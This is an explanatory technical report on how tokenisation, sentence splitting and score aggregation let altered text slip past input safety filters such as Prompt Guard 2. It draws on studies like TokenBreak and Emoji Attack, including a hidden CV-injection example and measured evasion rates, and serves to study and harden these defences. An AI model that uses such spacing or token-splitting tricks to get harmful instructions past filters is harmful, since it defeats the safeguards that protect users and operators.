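# How tokenisation and sentence splitting weaken input safety filters, and how to design filters that withstand it

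## What does an input safety filter do with a prompt?

An input safety filter is a program or model that screens a prompt before it reaches the language model that will answer it, called the target model. Developers place these filters in front of chatbots and agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls tools along the way). If the filter classifies a prompt as harmful, the application refuses or discards it. Otherwise the target model receives it.

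An input safety filter divides a prompt into smaller pieces before classifying it. Filters built on a model split the text into tokens (units of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model receives as numbers), and many also split long texts into sentences or fixed-length segments. An extra space, an unusual character or a missing full stop can move these splits, which may change the filter's result even when the target model still interprets the text correctly.

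### The attacks, and where the filter sits

The two attacks that matter most here are prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to follow instructions in untrusted text by exploiting the way an application joins that text to its developer's instructions in one prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user sends to try to get round the restrictions on the model's output. Both definitions follow the glossary in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025).

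In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. A filter that checked only the recruiter's messages would miss it, because the instruction is in the CV.

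The filter therefore has to cover every route by which text reaches the target model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source set of safeguards that Meta runs in production. Its classifier scans both the user's messages and the output of the agent's tools. If it flags a web page that the agent has fetched, the system drops the page before the target model processes it.

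Developers cannot leave this sorting to the target model. As David C explains, a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A filter is an attempt to impose one from outside. He thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" it. A buyer can reasonably ask how far a filter lowers the risk, and at what price.

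### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. LlamaFirewall, for instance, lets any developer who can write a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters) add their own scanner. Such lists are fast, and anyone can see why they blocked a prompt. But they match characters without regard to meaning, so a pattern for "free delivery" with one space misses the same phrase with two spaces. David C is wary of the whole approach because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a prompt.

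A small classifier is a neural network that developers train on examples of harmful and harmless prompts to score new prompts. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced the first version as a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), "suitable for filtering inputs into an LLM".

Using a full language model as the classifier takes the most compute. Meta's Llama Guard, according to *DecipherGuard* (2025), is a Llama model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into safe and unsafe. A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and instruct a general model to act as the checker. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses this approach. After each step an agent takes, a language model compares the step with the user's original request.

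The rest of this report uses Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in April 2025, as its example of a small classifier. The model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, lists two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both take at most 512 tokens at a time and label them "benign" or "malicious". The larger one builds on a multilingual model, while the smaller one lacks multilingual pre-training and does worse outside English.

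The filter labels a prompt "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not its content is harmful. A plainly worded request for something dangerous is therefore outside the filter's scope, and Meta presents the filter as a complement to filters for harmful content. The figure of 86 million parameters excludes the table that converts tokens into numerical form. Microsoft's *mDeBERTa V3 base*, the model card for the underlying model, lists a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and another 190 million parameters for that table. Roughly two thirds of the model is therefore token lookup, and a fairly small network classifies the prompt.

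### One sentence through the pipeline

A tokeniser is a program that turns text into tokens using fixed rules and a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes the order in which a tokeniser processes a text such as the harmless prompt "Please move our café meeting to 3 p.m. on Friday." The settings below are common options and are not specific to Prompt Guard.

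The program first normalises the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form. Hugging Face's *Components* lists converting capitals to lowercase and stripping accents among the options, which together give "please move our cafe meeting to 3 p.m. on friday." These changes do no damage here, but in other prompts they can make "résumé" the same as "resume" and "US" the same as "us", and no later step can restore the difference.

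Next the program splits the text into words. One rule splits at every word boundary and separates punctuation, which yields 14 pieces, with "p.m." broken into four. Another rule splits only at white space, which yields ten pieces, with "p.m." whole and the last full stop attached to "friday". Both rules discard the white space, so the filter has no record of whether two words were separated by one space, five spaces or a line break.

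The tokeniser then looks up each piece in its vocabulary and replaces it with a number. If a word is missing, the tokeniser splits it into fragments that are in the vocabulary, so the word no longer reaches the model as a unit. Some tokenisers also replace anything they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, which makes those characters indistinguishable to the model. Finally, the program adds a marker token at each end. If every piece of the example is in the vocabulary, the 14 pieces become 16 tokens.

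Prompt Guard 2 scores text in an inspection window of 512 tokens, which easily holds sixteen tokens but not a long document. If the developer has switched on truncation, the tokeniser cuts the text at the maximum length and the filter never scores the rest. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The filter then scores all of the text, but a cut can separate parts that belong together.

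Some filters instead split the text into sentences before any of the steps above. A crude rule that ends a sentence at every full stop would turn the example into "Please move our café meeting to 3 p.", "m." and "on Friday." The request and the day are then in different fragments, so a filter that scores each fragment separately never scores the whole instruction.

The classifier now computes a score for each window or sentence. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* defines this score as the probability of the "malicious" class, so a higher score means more risk. Meta shows a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!", and a request to move a meeting should score about the same. The score is the only information the filter now has about the text, and it doesn't include a reason.

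When a prompt is split into several pieces, aggregation combines their scores into one. Suppose a long email fills three windows that score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. The filter blocks the email if it uses the highest score, 0.90, but passes it if it uses the average, 0.31. Averaging dilutes a short attack in a long text. Taking the highest score avoids this and fits Meta's stated aim of catching violations anywhere in a long prompt, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm.

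The last step compares the result with a threshold. The Mozilla.ai software passes a prompt if "benign" is the more likely of the two classes, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The verdict does not show how close the score was to the threshold, so a prompt that scored 0.49 looks the same as one that scored 0.01.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful prompt that the filter lets through, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts it lets through. A false positive is a harmless prompt that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it blocks.

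Changing the threshold trades false negatives against false positives, while the filter and its scores stay the same. For example, a filter might score 10 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks eight harmful prompts and two harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%. At 0.2, it blocks nine harmful prompts but also nine harmless ones. At 0.9, it blocks no harmless prompts but lets four harmful ones through.

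Comparisons between filters therefore have to hold one error rate fixed. Meta sets the threshold so that the false positive rate is 1%, then reports recall, the share of attacks the filter catches (one minus the false negative rate). The third column below applies the recall figures to 1,000 attacks, and the last gives the time to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

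| Filter | Recall at 1% false positives (English) | Attacks let through, of 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 788 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 25 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 113 | 19.3 ms |

Because most traffic is harmless, a filter with a 1% false positive rate can block more harmless prompts than attacks. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, the 86M model would block 975 of them, along with 990 of the 99,000 harmless prompts.

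The table also shows how the area under the curve (AUC), a popular summary figure, can mislead. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes over all possible thresholds, with 1 as the perfect value. Meta gives .987 for the first Prompt Guard and .998 for the 86M successor, but at the threshold a developer might use, the older filter misses more than thirty times as many attacks. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print .98 for the newer model, probably because a digit dropped out, as the rest of the row agrees with the card.) All these numbers come from a private Meta benchmark that outsiders cannot check.

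For agents, Chennabasappa and colleagues instead choose each filter's threshold so that false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. They test the filters on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic tasks with attacks planted in the tool output. At these thresholds, according to the model card, the 86M model prevents 81.2% of attacks and the 22M model prevents 78.4%, compared with 22.2% for the best of three competing filters.

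Rates like these measure how the filter performs on the benchmark's own formatting. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter classifies a prompt differently if it scores 0.55 in one layout and 0.45 in another, and the benchmark's false negative rate doesn't measure this change.

### Two readings of one text

If the verdict is "benign", the application passes only the original text to the target model, which divides it again with its own tokeniser. In the example, the target model may well receive the accent on "café", the capital in "Friday" and the line breaks, all of which the filter discarded. It also takes in the whole prompt at once, whereas the filter took it in as windows or sentences. A segmentation mismatch is any such difference in how the filter and the target model divide or take in the same text.

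The target model also has far more capacity than the classifier. A target model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.3, has about 250 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, counting the token table. It can often work out the meaning of badly formatted text from context when the small classifier can't. If that text contains an attack, the classifier may miss it, producing a false negative. The classifier can also wrongly flag harmless text, such as a passage copied from a PDF with odd line breaks, because the passage may not resemble any of the harmless examples in its training data.

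NIST describes a similar gap within a single model, which can interpret some inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Putting a weaker filter in front of a stronger model recreates this gap between two programs, because the model can interpret some inputs that the filter can't.

Making the filter more like the target model would reduce the mismatch between them, but NIST warns that detection systems may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor, meaning that both go wrong on the same input. A large filter can also be evaded. Llama Guard is itself a language model, yet *DecipherGuard* found that unsafe prompts could get past it after only a change of encoding or language.

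Developers accept a small filter mainly to limit delay and cost. The filter runs before the target model starts, so the user waits for it, and an agent waits again for every web page or file it fetches. Prompt Guard 2 needs 19 or 92 milliseconds per window. In a log that Chennabasappa and colleagues reproduce, two AlignmentCheck calls to a large model took about 860 and 1,490 milliseconds. AlignmentCheck judges an agent's actions rather than incoming prompts, so the comparison is only of speed. The small model is also cheap to rent. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a price page from the hosting company Groq, lists $0.04 per million tokens, so scanning a 10,000-token document costs four hundredths of a cent.

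The larger checker, AlignmentCheck, stopped more attacks than the 86M classifier, but agents also completed fewer tasks. In replays of AgentDojo with one type of attack, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without any safeguard, 7.5% with the classifier and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% without a safeguard to 47.0% with the classifier and 43.1% with AlignmentCheck. A smaller language model would save time, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the smallest Llama models raised far more false alarms in that role. They recommend full alignment checks for high-security applications, such as agents that handle sensitive data. A full second of delay is hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, which leaves the small classifier, with a delay of about a tenth of a second and a limit of 512 tokens.

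## How does a tokeniser divide words, and why does the division affect the verdict?

A tokeniser splits any word missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces, and there are often several ways to do this.

Developers split words because no fixed list covers a whole language. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the typical vocabulary of a neural model at 30,000 to 50,000 words, while people keep coining names and compounds without limit. A vocabulary that also contains pieces of words can cover all of them. The three common algorithms are byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram, and they can divide the same letters differently. For example, if someone accidentally leaves out the space in "the reports", each algorithm may divide "thereports" in a different way.

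### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression, which Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words. It first learns a list of merges from a large body of text:

1. Write every word as a sequence of single characters, with a marker at the end.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs.
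4. Count again and repeat, up to a number of merges that the developer has chosen.

The vocabulary then consists of the original characters plus one new symbol per merge. To divide new text, the tokeniser splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, so frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, four merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" divide the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

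A tokeniser's output depends on the order of its merges as well as its vocabulary. Suppose a tokeniser has merged the letters of "thereports" into "the", "re" and "ports". It could next merge "the" + "re" into "there", or "re" + "ports" into "reports". It applies whichever merge comes earlier in its list, which uses up the "re" and rules out the other. Two tokenisers with the same vocabulary could therefore divide the string differently, one into "there" + "ports" and the other into "the" + "reports". Counts in the training text determine the merge order, regardless of what the sentence means.

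Most current language models use a version of BPE that starts from bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of characters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this procedure has no random element, so the same text always produces the same tokens.

### WordPiece

WordPiece is the tokeniser of BERT, a Google language model on which developers have built many small classifiers. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. WordPiece first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on what remains until it reaches the end. It puts "##" before every piece after the first, so "johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son".

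WordPiece learns its vocabulary by merging, much as BPE does, but Kudo (2018) notes in *Subword Regularization* that WordPiece chooses merges by their effect on likelihood rather than by raw frequency. The merges are not used after the vocabulary is built. According to *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024), the longest-match rule works with any subword vocabulary.

A tokeniser with a toy vocabulary of "the", "there", "##ports" and "##reports" splits "thereports" into "there" and "##ports". It picks "there" over "the" because "there" is longer, and only "##ports" can follow. It never tries "##reports" because it chooses the first piece before examining the rest of the word and does not go back.

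The rule can also lose a whole word, because if the program reaches a point where nothing in the vocabulary matches, it replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token, including the parts it had already matched. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary, using which the program divides "abcdz" into four pieces but turns "abcz" into a single unknown token.

### Unigram

Kudo's own algorithm, Unigram, compares complete divisions with one another. Each token in the vocabulary $V$ has a probability $p$. The model assumes that tokens occur independently, so the probability of a division $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

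$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i), \qquad \sum_{x \in V} p(x) = 1$$

The tokeniser returns the most probable member of $S(X)$, the set of all divisions of the text $X$ that the vocabulary allows:

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x} \in S(X)} P(\mathbf{x})$$

Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying very small numbers. Suppose the log-probabilities are −4 for "the", −9 for "reports", −6 for "there" and −10 for "ports". Then "the" + "reports" totals −13 and "there" + "ports" totals −16. Unigram picks the division with the higher total, "the" + "reports". With natural logarithms, the gap of 3 makes this division about 20 times as probable as the other.

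Comparing every division would take too long. A string of ten letters has 512 possible divisions, and each further letter doubles the number. The Viterbi algorithm instead works from left to right and keeps, for each position, only the best division of the text up to that point. In the example, it records −4 at the end of "the" and −6 at the end of "there". It can reach the end of the string from "the" by adding "reports", for −13, or from "there" by adding "ports", for −16. It keeps the better total and traces the route back to recover the division. This method still finds the best division because the tokens are independent, so the best way to reach a position doesn't depend on what comes after it.

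The probabilities come from training. The developer starts with a vocabulary that is much too large, for example every character plus the most frequent strings of characters, and looks for the probabilities that maximise the likelihood of the training sentences $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(|D|)}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s=1}^{|D|} \log \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in S(X^{(s)})} P(\mathbf{x})$$

The inner sum covers every possible division of a sentence, since the training text doesn't come with a correct one. Expectation-maximisation, an iterative method, finds suitable token probabilities. The program then calculates how far $\mathcal{L}$ would fall without each token and keeps the 80% or so whose removal would lower it most. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is small enough, always keeping single characters.

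Unigram chooses the sensible split in the example, "the" + "reports", only because it has the highest total log-probability. If "reports" had a log-probability of −13, that total would drop to −17 and the tokeniser would choose "there" + "ports".

Splitting "thereports" correctly into "the" and "reports" does not restore the missing space. Kudo's tokeniser treats a space as part of the token that follows it, so "world" has separate entries with and without a preceding space, numbered 255 and 12295 in one of the paper's examples. The "reports" in "thereports" is likewise a different token from the one the classifier normally receives for that word. WordPiece has the same effect because it marks pieces that occur inside a word. Unigram's advantage may therefore be smaller in practice than the toy example suggests. The TokenBreak study tested that advantage on real filters.

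### Why unfamiliar pieces weaken the evidence

The first layer of a classifier replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of values that the model learned in training. The token numbers don't show that two divisions come from the same text. Kudo gives several token sequences for "Hello World", including [13586, 137, 255] and [320, 7363, 255]. A network has to learn from examples that these sequences mean the same thing, and it rarely gets such examples, because the tokeniser produces the same division every time.

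Consider a simple classifier that selects office messages about reports. In its training data, the token "reports" appears in thousands of relevant messages and gets a weight of 2.0. "Ports" appears mostly in messages about shipping and gets −0.5. "The" and "there" have a weight of 0. If the classifier selects any message that scores above 1, it selects "the" + "reports", which scores 2.0. It misses "thereports" when the tokeniser divides it into "there" + "ports", which scores −0.5. The weights are reasonable, but the missing space has removed the token "reports", which the classifier used to identify relevant messages.

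Real filters are less brittle than this, because a neural network uses the surrounding tokens to interpret each one. The network may still connect "there" + "ports" with "reports" if the rest of the message is about quarterly figures. The split then weakens the evidence without removing it, and whether the verdict changes depends on how far the original score was from the threshold.

Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025), in *Emoji Attack*, call this weakness token segmentation bias. By their definition, it arises when tokenisation produces sub-tokens whose embeddings are distributed differently from those of the original tokens, which unintentionally changes how the model interprets the text. They studied judge models, which check a target model's output, rather than filters that screen prompts. When they changed how the words in 402 short offensive phrases divided into tokens, the share that four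 open judge models marked unsafe fell by an average of 12%. One of the four, Llama Guard, was less likely to mark a phrase unsafe the further the change moved the embedding.

This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the 12% figure doesn't transfer easily to input filters. Most of the phrases were two or three words long, so the judges had almost no context for recovering a damaged word, and a full prompt would give them more.

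Wei and colleagues changed the text in order to change the tokens, so the tokeniser may not be the only cause of their results. Even a model that read single letters would have received a different string. Tests that use look-alike or invisible characters have the same problem. An experimenter can separate the effect of the tokens from that of the text by training models that differ only in their tokeniser, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did with fourteen models in *TokSuite*, or by keeping the text fixed and changing only the tokens.

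### Canonical and non-canonical tokenisation

The canonical tokenisation of a text is the sequence of tokens that the model's own tokeniser returns for it. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells exactly the same text is non-canonical. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the set of all valid tokenisations of a string $x$ as

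$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t \in V^{*} : \operatorname{decode}(t) = x \,\}$$

where $V^{*}$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens and "decode" turns tokens back into text. The canonical tokenisation is one member of this set. For example, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, report that the Llama 3 tokeniser divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", though "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary and spell the same word.

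Which tokenisation is canonical depends on the tokeniser. With the toy vocabularies above, "there" + "ports" is the canonical tokenisation of "thereports" for WordPiece but non-canonical for Unigram.

Someone who can submit only text cannot choose between these sequences, because the application runs the tokeniser, which returns the canonical one. To get different tokens, they have to type different text, which has its own canonical sequence. Choosing tokens directly requires access to the model's input after the tokeniser, which people have when they run an open model on their own computer.

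Geh and colleagues found that non-canonical tokens can weaken a model's safety training, but they acknowledge that a service which accepts only strings blocks the technique. An ordinary input filter also receives text and tokenises it itself, so their result doesn't show that such a filter is open to the same attack.

Non-canonical tokens can also reach a model without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes prune or replace a vocabulary after training, which changes how the same text divides. The developer of a filter might trim the token table to save memory, since it makes up about two thirds of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The tokeniser would then split some words into pieces that were rare or absent in the classifier's training.

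### How a large model puts a word back together

Large language models partly reverse the tokeniser's division of words. Their first layers combine the pieces of a word into an internal representation close to that of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenisation.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", and split them into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They fed the pieces to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after 100 tokens of ordinary context. At each layer, they compared the model's internal state at the last piece with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. By the middle layers, the original word's embedding was the nearest in more than 80% of cases.

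In the second part of the experiment, which is closer to what a filter faces, Kaplan and colleagues introduced random typing errors into the words and let the tokeniser divide the result as usual. The share of words the model recovered fell to about 40%. Typing errors remove or rearrange letters that are left intact when a correctly spelled word is split, so the model has less information for identifying the word. Studies of non-canonical tokenisation therefore probably overstate how well a model copes with the altered text that an ordinary user can send.

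In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) copied internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts of the network join the pieces of a word. In Llama 2, this process begins in the second of 32 layers and has two steps. First, the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. Then a feed-forward network in the same layer combines that signal with the last piece to form the word.

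The two steps don't always succeed. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted almost the same next tokens as after the whole word, such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it had treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A person would probably find the second division more natural, so it is hard to guess from the pieces which words a model will fail to recognise.

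The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined. The number of layers they took depended on how the model encodes token positions, not on its size. Models using one common method needed one to five layers, and those using an older method needed five to ten. A small classifier with a dozen layers may therefore be deep enough to rejoin words. If it does so less reliably than a larger model, the cause is more likely to be what it has learned.

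### How much meaning survives

Zheng and colleagues measured the overall effect by testing three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks with random non-canonical tokenisations. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the share of its normal performance that each model lost when the text was split randomly and when it was split into single characters.

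| Model | Test | Loss, random division | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Zheng and colleagues | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 23.8% | 41.0% |

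The models kept most of their ability even when every word was split into single letters, which hardly ever happens in their training data. Zheng and colleagues tested mainly in English, and Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much in the multilingual test. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found English more stable than most other languages in their own study. A filter's results in English are therefore a poor guide to how it will handle unusual divisions in Basque or Hungarian.

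More pieces generally meant a larger loss. This matters for prompts with odd formatting, because tokenisers break unusual text into more, shorter tokens (*Broken-Token*, 2025). The position of the boundaries also matters in itself, since most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only divisions within 5% of the canonical length.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how models interpret unusual tokens. Llama 3.1 could correctly repeat an unusually divided word about nine times out of ten. But when it had to say which of two words was misspelled, one with a real error and one merely divided in an unusual way, it did little better than chance. The model had identified the word but also treated it as a spelling mistake. Identifying the word is enough for a target model, which can still answer a badly spelled request, but a classifier must also give the misspelled version the same score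 as the correct one.

### Why a small classifier recovers less

Model size accounts for part of the difference. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen 3 on a question-answering task, and the loss from random divisions fell from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 12.0% with 8 billion and 10.8% with 14 billion. On mathematical problems, it fell from 21.1% with the smallest model to 16.2% with the largest. These gains are modest for a model more than three times as large. Even the smallest model is over forty times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2, excluding the latter's token table, so we can't tell from this trend how much a classifier of that size would lose.

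Training probably matters more. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that random divisions reduced accuracy by 29.8% in a Llama model with about a billion parameters that had been trained only on canonical tokens. Models trained on randomly varied divisions were more robust. This supports the view that the difficulty comes from unfamiliar divisions, since the varied training changes only the divisions in the training data.

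Ghosh and Jyothi also present varied training as an effective remedy, but their figures are less encouraging. Their best version raised accuracy on randomly divided text from 71.8% to 74.8%, and on canonical text from 78.3% to 81.8%. The model got better at the task but no more tolerant of odd divisions, since the relative loss was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it. The variety did help somewhat, because the same amount of extra training on canonical tokens alone left a relative loss of 9.4%.

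Geh and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour in particular might depend on familiar tokens because of how models are trained. A model learns what words mean from an enormous amount of text, in which related forms of a word are divided in many different ways. It then learns what to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, nearly all in their canonical form. The model can therefore interpret a strangely divided request correctly but fail to apply its safety training. A small classifier probably has the same weakness, since it also goes through general pre-training and then learns from a limited set of labelled prompts. It is also less able to interpret the text in the first place.

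A classifier might be at a further disadvantage because it returns a single score instead of generating text. Zheng and colleagues found that models were slightly more robust when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. They suggest that a model produces its answer in canonical tokens, which gives it clean text to build on. But Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite pattern, with smaller losses on multiple-choice tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

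None of these studies compares a small safety classifier with a large model on the same altered text. Ghosh and Jyothi ran the closest experiment. They reduced each sentence to a single vector, much as a classifier does before it computes a score, and used the vector to find the sentence's translation in another language. All three models found fewer correct translations when the tokens were non-canonical, even though the letters were unchanged. The loss was greatest in Thai and generally smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

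## Does a different tokeniser make a filter more robust?

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, call a Unigram tokeniser the best defence against spelling changes that alter how a filter divides words. If they are right, a developer could make a filter more robust just by choosing a model family that uses Unigram. The authors, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, tested nine public classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic comments. For each task, one classifier uses BPE, one WordPiece and one Unigram.

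Each classifier received 1,000 texts for its task. Schulz and colleagues then made small spelling changes to the texts it had detected and counted how many of these detections flipped to "harmless". Their paper gives the share of texts detected, $D$, and the share of those detections that flipped, $F$. Together these give the share of all texts that the classifier still detects after the changes:

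$$D \times (1 - F)$$

This formula counts a text as a miss if the classifier missed it in its original spelling, because an attacker whose text already gets through has no reason to alter it.

| Task | Tokeniser | Detected ($D$) | Detections flipped ($F$) | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 60.9% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 51.8% |
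| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 93.9% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 20.9% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Toxicity | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 58.6% |
| Toxicity | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 18.8% |
| Toxicity | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | 87.7% |

The three Unigram models made 2,231 detections in total, and none flipped. On the spam and toxicity tasks, they also detected the most texts to begin with, so the advice looks excellent there.

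For prompt injection, the flip rate is misleading. The Unigram model's verdicts never flipped, but it caught only 356 of the 1,000 prompts, while the BPE model still caught 609 after the spelling changes. Choosing a filter by flip rate alone would therefore mean choosing the one that misses the most attacks.

The prompt injection figures also need to be read with some caution. The prompts came from Mosscap, a game in which players try to attack a language model, but some of the players' messages may not have been attacks, and a classifier would have been right not to flag those. The paper also doesn't report false positive rates or compare the classifiers at the same rate, so the BPE model may have caught more attacks partly because it flags more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

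### How much of this is the tokeniser?

The study tested only one classifier for each combination of task and tokeniser, so it can't separate the tokeniser's effect from that of other differences between the models. All three BPE models belong to the RoBERTa family, the WordPiece models are BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram models are DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. These families differ in design and pre-training, and different developers fine-tuned the classifiers on different data. In the paper's worked example, the WordPiece model also lowercases its input, but the other two don't.

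Results vary widely even with the same tokeniser. The flip rate for WordPiece is 11.90% on prompt injection and 78.93% on spam. The BPE prompt injection model has a flip rate of 2.09%, which is much closer to the Unigram models than to the BPE toxicity model's 25.26%. Nine models are too few to support Schulz and colleagues' conclusion that knowing a model's family is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

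They also tested only one type of spelling change, which suits Unigram. Unigram can often find a familiar word inside a longer string, as it did with "thereports". A change that breaks up the word itself would remove this advantage.

Altıntaş and colleagues made a better controlled comparison, using fourteen language models of about a billion parameters each that differ only in their tokeniser. Native speakers of five languages altered simple questions in realistic ways, for example with typing errors, missing accents or decorative characters. The model with a Unigram tokeniser lost 22% of its accuracy on average, the one with WordPiece 24%, and those with BPE between 22% and 27%.

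Even Unigram's small lead over WordPiece comes from its handling of decorative characters. The Unigram tokeniser in this test converts them to ordinary letters before it divides the text, and it lost only 11% on that category, against an average of 53%. Without that category, Unigram lost slightly more on average than WordPiece (about 23% against 20%). Unigram did better than WordPiece on English typing errors and similar noise (12% against 18%), which most resemble the changes in TokenBreak, but one of the BPE models lost only 11%.

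The results come from language models answering questions, and nobody chose the errors to deceive the models, so the results don't rule out a larger advantage for Unigram in a safety classifier under attack. But they make it unlikely that the algorithm alone explains the difference between 0% and 79%.

The most robust model in the set used TokenMonster rather than one of the three common algorithms. It lost 17% on average across all five languages. TokenMonster has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it makes the model more robust by giving a word the same tokens more consistently. For example, unlike many tokenisers, it treats "hello" the same with or without a space in front. However, the model was less accurate than others on unaltered text. Model size made less difference than the tokeniser. Versions of one model with 300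 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

### Did the target still understand the text?

A flipped verdict matters only if the target model can still follow the altered prompt. Schulz and colleagues counted flips over thousands of texts, but they showed that the model still understood the altered text for only two prompts, both sent to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. It responded to each altered prompt much as it had to the original, and in one case both responses were refusals. For spam and toxicity, where the target is a human reader, the paper gives a few example sentences that are still easy to read.

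The flip rates are therefore upper limits on how often an attack would succeed, though the true rates may not be much lower. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is a hard test of comprehension, and most models that companies would put behind a filter are larger and cope better with misspelled text.

### Borrowing a Unigram tokeniser

A developer can't simply replace an existing classifier's tokeniser, because the classifier was trained on that tokeniser's token numbers. Schulz and colleagues propose a workaround that needs no retraining. A Unigram tokeniser first splits the text into pieces. The program then looks up each piece in the classifier's vocabulary and passes the matching number to the classifier. If a piece isn't in the vocabulary, the classifier's own tokeniser splits it further.

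If the WordPiece vocabulary contains both words that Unigram finds in "thereports", the classifier receives the same two tokens as for "the reports", so the missing space doesn't affect its output.

The workaround reduced the average flip rate of the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers from 33.09% to 12.63%, but the benefit was very uneven:

| Task | Tokeniser | Flipped before | Flipped after | Reduction |
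|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 2.09% | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 11.90% | 0.17% | 99% |
| Spam | BPE | 4.28% | 4.08% | 5% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 78.93% | 29.74% | 62% |
| Toxicity | BPE | 25.26% | 18.88% | 25% |
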